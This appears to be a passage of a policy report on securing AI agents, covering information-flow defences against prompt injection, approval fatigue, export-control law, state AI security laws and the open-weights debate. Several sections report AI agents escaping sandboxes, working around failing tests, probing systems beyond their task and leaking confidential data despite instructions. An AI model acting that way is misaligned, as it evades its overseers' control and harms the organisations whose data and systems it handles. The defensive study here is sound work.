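Most of these systems also record whether data comes from a trusted source. An agent that has read an outsider's message may be following instructions hidden in it, so it needs approval before it does anything with serious consequences, such as installing software. Defending against this kind of attack, called prompt injection, is the main purpose of both Flowsh and Kolluri and colleagues' system.

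Because of that purpose, both teams tested their systems with an exception to the ban on writing. If an agent has read only trusted material, it may send secret data to anyone, because no outsider could have manipulated it. This lets an employee easily send a confidential file to a new client, but it does not protect the company from an honest mistake. Suppose an employee tells the coding agent to send the contractor "the specification", and the agent picks the recipe. The exception allows the agent to send it, because the agent has read only the company's own files. A company that worries about this would have to remove the exception, and its agents would then need approval more often.

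### How agents lose the ability to send anything

The labels in these systems only become stricter as an agent works. In the system that *APPA* (2026) describes, for example, each new piece of data either tightens the agent's restrictions or leaves them unchanged.

A rough calculation shows how quickly this can stop an agent from communicating. Suppose that the contractor may see 90% of the files that the coding agent opens in its normal work, and that the restricted files turn up at random. After n files, the chance that the agent may still write to the contractor is

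0.9ⁿ

This is 35% after ten files, 12% after 20 and 0.5% after 50. A coding agent can open 50 files within minutes.

Messages between agents spread the restrictions further. If the coding agent reads the recipe and then briefs nine other agents in the company, none of the ten may write to the contractor afterwards. Designers of military computers had a similar problem in the 1960s. Under one scheme, checking a spelling in a shared dictionary while writing a secret report made the dictionary secret too.

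The simplest remedy is to start a new session with an empty memory, but the agent then loses everything it has learned about the task. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a less drastic remedy, a system called FIDES. Its main model can pass on a document without reading it. If the model needs a fact from the document, it can ask a separate model that has no tools. The coding agent could pass the recipe this way to the program that starts a training run, and could still write to the contractor afterwards. This method would not help an agent that has to understand the recipe, for example to work out why a run failed.

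Labelling each sentence of the agent's working text separately would also help, but it isn't possible. A language model draws on all of that text at once, so no one can reliably tell which source influenced a particular sentence of its reply.

### Deciding what to release

Someone eventually has to decide that a message is safe to send even though the labels forbid it, which is called declassification. Bell's model allowed this by exempting trusted programs from the ban on writing, but only after someone had shown that they would not mix secret and public information. No one can yet show this for a language model.

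Kolluri and colleagues have a person decide separately whether to approve each blocked message. They considered letting the person declassify a whole document, but rejected this because the right answer depends heavily on the situation. The contractor might need one number from a document they otherwise shouldn't see.

However, users accept about 93% of the permission requests from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the requests add up, according to an Anthropic finding that Kim and colleagues cite.

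*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) assigns this check to another language model. The model receives only the protected records and the proposed message, and it clears the message only if it judges the two to be unrelated in meaning. It does not tire as a person would, but it can make mistakes, so the system no longer offers a firm guarantee.

A message is easier to approve if it contains less. *MNC* (2026) proposes limiting each message to what the recipient needs for its task. For example, a person's agent may know why that person is busy, but the agent arranging a meeting needs only a time when they are free. Several messages that each disclose a little can still reveal a secret together, so checking each message by itself is not enough.

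Another approach is to search messages for protected information and remove it only when the recipient should not have it. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) tested this in 485 scenarios where agents passed on protected information during routine work, without any attacker. Selective removal cut disclosure from 96.7% to about 29% and kept 94% of permitted disclosures. Removing all protected information from every message stopped about as many leaks but kept only 20.5% of permitted disclosures.

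Almost all the remaining leaks happened because the program did not recognise the protected information, and a training technique would probably be harder to spot than a name or an account number. Bell's rule avoids this problem because it does not depend on what a message says, but it also blocks many harmless messages.

### Security and task success

Agents protected by early information-flow systems completed up to 30% fewer tasks than unprotected agents on AgentDojo, a set of tests based on banking, travel and office work. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair. Many companies already require a person to approve an agent's important actions, so comparisons should also measure how much work an agent can finish without asking anyone.

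Prudentia tells the agent about the rules in advance so that it can take them into account when planning. With OpenAI's o3-mini model and no human approvals, Prudentia completed 59% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 50% for FIDES, the system it builds on. An agent without labels had to ask for approval before every important action, so it could finish only 24% of the tasks without asking.

Coding agents do much of their work by typing commands into a shell, a program that runs other programs. A single command can open hundreds of files and contact several websites, and it is often impossible to predict which ones. Flowsh, which Microsoft researchers published in November 2026, therefore monitors each command as it runs. It records which files the command reads, checks each network request before it is sent, and holds back changes to files until it has checked them against the rules.

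Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 tasks, such as managing email and comparing a confidential project with published research, and ran each task three times. They also set up 19 attacks. Once the agent had read an attacker's text, the attacker controlled everything the agent wrote, so the results do not depend on how well the model resists manipulation.

They ran every test with a person available to approve actions and again with nobody available. The approver was imaginary and never made a mistake.

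| Protection | Tasks completed with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed without approvals | Successful attacks without approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no restrictions | 96% | 6.7 | 94% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76% | 5.7 | 76% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47% | 0 | 47% | 0 of 39 |
| Simple information-flow control | 61% | 1.8 | 35% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 88% | 1.2 | 59% | 0 of 40 |

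Flowsh completed more tasks than the other systems that stopped every attack. With a person available to give approvals, it completed nearly as many as the unrestricted agent while asking far fewer questions. Without approvals, it succeeded in all 24 runs that did not combine untrusted and confidential data, but in only six of the 27 that did. With approvals, it succeeded in 21 of those 27.

The contractor's request would create this combination because it brings an outsider's message together with the company's private files. With Flowsh, the company's agents could do most of their internal work alone, but an employee would still have to make many of the decisions about what the contractor may see.

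The results are promising but come from a small set of tasks that Flowsh's own designers wrote, and a real approver would make mistakes. Flowsh is also slower. In a speed test, it took between 0.4 and one second for each command, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for the unrestricted sandbox. On 89 programming tasks from the public test Terminal-Bench, an agent using Flowsh completed 62% without approvals, compared with 78% for the unrestricted agent.

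### Developers' rules of conduct

Labels work the same way however the model tends to behave. Developers also try to influence the model's behaviour by publishing rules for it and using them in training.

Anthropic does this with *Claude's Constitution*, released in January 2026. Claude may refuse to reveal a confidential system prompt but should not pretend it has none. It should treat instructions from an agent it does not work for as information, not orders, so a request from the contractor's agent would carry no authority by itself. Claude should also not try to copy itself out of its developer's control or help other AI systems, including other copies of Claude, escape human oversight.

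In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its rules, the Model Spec, around five broad values, the most basic of which is faithfulness to what people intend. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. In the contractor's case, the coding agent would have to work out that the company wants to share the results format but not the recipe, even if nobody has told it so.

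Microsoft published a draft code of conduct in September that puts human control above finishing a task. A model must fail a task if it can only finish by working around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). This would forbid what OpenAI's agents did when they could not solve their tests. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to apply a revised version from 2027.

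It is much less clear how well models follow such rules. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite one study in which negotiating agents leaked private information in up to 56% of cases despite explicit instructions not to. In another, models correctly identified sensitive information 98% of the time but still leaked it in about a third of their interactions, so clearer definitions of confidential material would probably not have helped much. Neither study tested whether models follow the three companies' documents.

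After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into systems outside its task. In early experiments, these attempts were more than 100 times rarer when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. Written instructions may therefore help a great deal, although the experiments did not separate their effect from the software's. Even a rare failure can still happen many times when a company runs as many agents as OpenAI did in that test.

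### Where these protections stop working

Information-flow control depends on correct labels. If an engineer pastes part of the recipe into a file that the contractor may read, the system will let an agent send that part to the contractor. One partial safeguard is to treat every unlabelled file as private, as Kim and colleagues do in one of their example settings.

The software that enforces the labels also has to be secure against the agent. Flowsh relies on a sandbox to stop commands from bypassing its checks, but OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes through previously unknown flaws. A company with very capable agents therefore needs other barriers around the system, such as the separate network restrictions OpenAI has added.

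Even when everything works as intended, a permitted message can carry hidden content that neither the labels nor a human reader would reveal.

The company's control is also limited to its own systems. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that an organisation loses its power to act alone once its agents work with those of other organisations. The company can label the two pages "for this contractor only", but the label has no effect on the contractor's computers unless they run a system that enforces it. Otherwise the company has to rely on its contract and the law.

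## What the law restricts, and the case for open sharing

A contract may let a company sue a contractor that misuses its training recipe, but governments have their own reasons to care where a design goes. US export law covers designs as well as physical goods, and newer laws in the European Union, California and New York require large AI developers to protect their models. These laws leave companies largely free to publish what they know, and many businesses and researchers want to keep that freedom.

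### How export control covers designs

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods with both civilian and military uses need an export licence. Its Export Administration Regulations also cover "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. This information can take almost any form, and *Technology Definitions*, from the Defense Department's DTSA, gives blueprints, formulae, engineering specifications and spoken communications as examples.

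Sending technology out of the United States, even by email, is an export. So is revealing it to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a deemed export is an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. According to *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, writing, speech or a look at a document can all "release" technology. An engineer in California who explains a controlled chip design to a visiting French colleague has therefore exported it to France.

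Many exports need no licence. The requirement depends on whether the item is on BIS's control list, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Designs for some chip-making machines are on the list. A general method for training language models has no entry of its own, so the company could probably send its recipe to most countries without a licence.

The rules also exempt published information, which eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines as unclassified technology that the public can obtain and pass on without restriction, for example from a website, a library or an open conference. The exemption does not cover files that a 3D printer or similar machine can use directly to make a firearm or its main parts, even if someone has posted them online.

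### The control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added model weights to the list through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. Open models were exempt. Closed models less powerful than the best open ones were also exempt, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, presumably because a foreign buyer could download a better open model.

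Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it planned to replace the rule, and BIS told its officials not to enforce it. Many people described this as a withdrawal, including the law firm Akin in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But the control stayed in the regulations until BIS formally removed it on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

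The rule that removed it is mainly about chips. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. As of December 2026, BIS has no standing licence requirement specifically for model weights. Its general restrictions on military uses and embargoed countries remain, and it can still send a company a letter requiring a licence for a particular product.

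### The order against two Anthropic models

BIS had used such a letter on June 12, 2026. It told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including the company's own employees, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The government feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). It could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Commerce Department let some vetted organisations use Mythos 5 from June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

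The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to a leading AI model. Anthropic's customers sent prompts and received answers, but could not see the model's weights or code. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also points to a bill that would give BIS power over remote access. Congress would have little need for the bill if BIS already had that power.

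The government could reply that distillation makes access a kind of transfer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because showing a foreign person in the United States a program's object code (the form a computer runs) is not a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility of distillation seems to be no better a reason for treating access as an export.

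The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, under which a single answer from a model could be "technology" if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. This theory seems to fit messages between agents better, because it depends on what an agent sends rather than on which model wrote it. But the Commerce Department's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

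Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out the government's side in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. On this view, export controls have always covered intangible technology, and if officials believed foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the details later. A customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later, leaving the legal basis for the order unsettled.

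### When an agent sends a controlled design abroad

Suppose the company's repository also holds a design for a chip-making machine that is on the control list. The coding agent attaches the design, without being asked, to a reply to the contractor's agent, which runs on a server in a country to which exporting the design requires a licence.

The company has most likely exported the design, because an export includes any transmission out of the United States "in any manner", and the company runs the agent, gave it the file and connected it to the outside world. BIS cannot fine the agent itself because an AI agent is not a legal person. The firm that developed the underlying model is a less likely target unless it also operates the agent.

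The contractor could be liable too. Anyone who causes a release of technology, to themselves or to another person, needs the same authorisation as an exporter. If the contractor's agent had tricked the coding agent into sending the file, BIS might argue that the contractor caused the release.

The company can face a civil penalty even if it did not know about the transfer. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a US appeals court held under an earlier export law that the government could penalise an exporter without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules. More serious charges depend on what people knew. The regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer this awareness if a company consciously disregards the facts or avoids learning them. A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation.

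| What the company knew | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and it had taken sensible precautions | Possible civil penalty, with the precautions in its favour |
| Its logs showed that the agent had sent out similar files, and staff ignored them | Probably "knowledge", so more serious violations are possible |
| Staff knew that the transfer was illegal and let it happen | Possible criminal charges |

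The middle row is the most worrying for companies that use many agents. Monitoring produces warnings, and a company that receives them and does not act may be in a worse legal position than one that never received any. Switching off the monitoring would not help, because deliberately avoiding the facts can also count as knowledge.

The answer is much less certain if the contractor is foreign but its agent runs on a server inside the United States. Nothing has crossed the border, so the company has exported the design only if it has released it to a foreign person. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. If the contractor's agent has stored the file but no human has opened it, the company could argue that no release has happened yet. BIS could answer that the agent was acting for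 the contractor and that the two companies had exchanged the design in writing. The current definitions come from the 2016 rule, which BIS wrote years before companies had agents that could read a design for them.

If an agent posts the design on a public website, others might become free to share it, because the exemption for published information does not explicitly require the owner's consent. That would not necessarily excuse the original posting.

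Agents can also break export rules by giving people access to a restricted model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies in June to check any autonomous agent that sent prompts or code to the two models. A foreign employee might use an ordinary internal tool without realising that an agent was passing their requests to a model they were not allowed to use.

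### Security duties in Europe, California and New York

Export controls restrict where a design may be sent, while three newer laws deal with how well developers secure their models. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure them, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes how. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's requirement applies to providers whether or not they sign. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require large developers to publish their safety practices and follow them.

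| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Normally, providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year | Much the same as California |
| What they must protect | The model and its hardware; the Code's detailed measures concentrate on unreleased weights | Unreleased weights | Unreleased weights |
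| Required strength | Enough to stop the attackers the provider names, including outside criminals and insiders | The developer decides and publishes its practices | The developer decides and publishes its practices |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Five days for a serious security breach | Usually 15 days | 72 hours |
| Start date | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

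The European Code is the most detailed, and it counts a model that copies its own weights out of the developer's control as an insider threat. Under California's law, a theft of weights is a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign state stole a developer's best model and no one was hurt, the developer would have no duty under that provision to tell anyone.

None of the three laws clearly protects know-how. The introductory text of the AI Act mentions securing algorithms as well as weights, but the Code has no equivalent of RAND's security levels for know-how. The company could leave its training recipe in a folder that every employee can read without breaking any of these laws, as long as this did not make its weights easier to steal. Trade-secret law covers the recipe, as it covered the documents Linwei Ding took from Google, but it punishes the thief and does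 not require the owner to keep the secret.

The thresholds will also catch fewer dangerous models over time. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as estimated earlier, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when California passed its law in September 2025 would need 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later. A new developer could then build an equally capable model and stay well below the state's limit. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) argues that small models weaken this kind of regulation because developers can train them cheaply and without attracting attention.

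The US government prefers a national approach. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot by itself repeal a state law. A second order, on June 2, 2026, created a voluntary scheme in which developers let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The letter to Anthropic came ten days later, although the company had already given the government a preview of its model. HSF Kramer therefore questions how voluntary the scheme is.

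### The case for openness

Secrecy makes it harder to find a model's flaws. Researchers outside a company cannot inspect closed weights or retrain the model to see what changes, and the company's own staff may be reluctant to publish embarrassing results. Much of the research in earlier sections relied on models that anyone can download. For example, Wang and colleagues tested their attack with Llama and Qwen, and Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models to imitate ChatGPT.

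Defenders also need information and tools. An administrator cannot repair a flaw that nobody has disclosed. If attackers have a model that is good at finding flaws, a hospital or small software company needs a similar model to find them first, but may not be among the few organisations that a leading developer trusts with one. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can also examine its systems without sending private data to another company.

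The June shutdown is perhaps the best argument about competition. Businesses around the world lost access to two of the most capable models because of a letter from one government to one company. Businesses running an open model on their own servers would have kept working. A design can't be recalled once it has been shared, which makes leaks dangerous but also protects lawful users from losing it.

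Research moves faster when people do not have to rediscover each other's results. Developers worldwide built on the public papers that introduced the transformer and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The second technique also helps make models refuse harmful requests, so if its inventors had kept it secret, their competitors might have released less controllable models for years. In theory, agents can benefit from disclosure too, because two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate where they otherwise would not.

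### Whether a disclosure helps attackers or defenders more

These benefits have to outweigh whatever attackers gain. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe proposed a way to compare the two. They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and how well they can use it. For defenders, they ask how much effort publication will bring to finding a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how easily it will reach everyone who needs it.

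A simple calculation shows why the last two questions matter so much. Suppose researchers find a software flaw and have a repair ready. Let h be the harm that one group of attackers could do each week while every machine has the flaw. If the researchers stay silent, there is a probability q that one group finds the flaw and uses it quietly for a year. The expected harm is

52 × q × h

If the researchers publish, m groups of attackers learn about the flaw immediately, but suppose that the number of unrepaired machines halves every week. The total harm is then

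m × h × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2 × m × h

Publishing does less harm if q is greater than m/26. With five groups of attackers, the researchers should publish if they think the chance that somebody else will find the flaw is above 19%. They can often reasonably assume this, especially now that AI tools search for flaws. Copy Fail, the Linux flaw described earlier, fits this pattern because administrators could repair their machines.

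The result depends heavily on how fast people install the repair. If the number of unrepaired machines halves only every four weeks, the required chance rises to 77%. Many hospitals and factories run old equipment that is hard to update, and agents can turn a published description into a working attack very quickly. This is why security researchers usually tell the software's maker first and publish after a delay.

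Suppose the disclosure is a design for a dangerous virus, and no repair exists. The halving never happens, so the harm in the year after publication is 52 × m × h. This is greater than the harm from silence whenever m is at least 1 and there is any chance that attackers would not have found the design themselves. Publication might eventually lead to a vaccine or help companies that make DNA recognise suspicious orders, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested and given to millions of people. The laboratory trial described earlier suggests that many attackers would also lack the skill to use the design, which makes publication less dangerous but not beneficial.

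Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that AI researchers had borrowed too readily from the debate about software flaws. Some AI discoveries may be like software flaws that are easy to fix, but others could enable harms that nobody can quickly prevent.

### The dispute over open weights

An open model contains many abilities, so it doesn't fit neatly into either case. Open models became a political issue in the United States in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and reports emerged that the Trump administration might restrict Chinese open models.

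On July 24, a group of companies including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft published an open letter against such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by August 3, including Google and OpenAI, which keep their best models closed. The letter makes most of the arguments for openness given above. It also warns that a few closed models would become single points of failure, because outsiders cannot see when somebody has breached or misused them. It asks the government to punish unlawful extraction of model outputs but not restrict distillation in general.

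Critics of the letter have pointed to the signatories' interests. The State of AI, a newsletter, observed that Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models. But non-profit groups such as Mozilla also signed, and a commercial motive does not make an argument wrong.

A more substantial objection is that the letter cites the success of open-source software as evidence that open models will be safer, a comparison Shevlane and Dafoe warned about. Programmers who find a flaw in open-source software can publish a fix for users to install. A developer that discovers its open model can help with biological weapons can publish a safer version, but people with bad intentions will keep the old one. The letter acknowledges that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, and it proposes more testing and protections against demonstrated harms. If a harm is severe and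 irreversible, protections adopted after it has been demonstrated may come too late.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments should keep the weights of the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, as they do with materials for nuclear and chemical weapons. Even rival states share an interest in this. The comparison is imperfect because open models, unlike uranium, are neither scarce nor hard to copy.

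On November 20, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published a report on Chinese open models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees had examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the Cursor coding tool, used these models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies were using them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. DoorDash had also signed the July letter.

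The chairmen compare these models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American telephone networks bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to create a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. The chairmen think models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into products without revealing where it came from. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

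The chairmen's most serious evidence concerns hacking. An American developer reported in September that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. The developer may compete with Zhipu, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also found Zhipu's model to be the most capable open model yet for cyber operations. The chairmen say that anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. They also describe break-ins at South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

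Supporters of open models reply that a business can run a downloaded model on its own servers without sending data to China, and can test it for suspicious behaviour, though tests may miss hidden behaviour. Michele Catasta, head of AI at the coding company Replit, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent. Supporters also argue that restrictions on American companies would do little about attacks like those in South Korea, because criminals abroad could still download the same weights, and that a ban could leave American defenders with worse tools than their attackers.

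Both sides want the United States to build competitive open models, and a bill to promote them was already advancing in Congress in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The chairmen object mainly to Chinese control. But an American model with the same hacking skills would be just as useful to a criminal once its weights were public.

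Releasing a model in stages may be a better way to handle hacking skills. In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to the US government and a few dozen technology and security companies, which could use it to find and repair flaws before others had a comparable tool. If Zhipu's model really caught up by September, the defenders had about five months. That is enough time to repair a lot of software but would be far too little to prepare for a new biological weapon.
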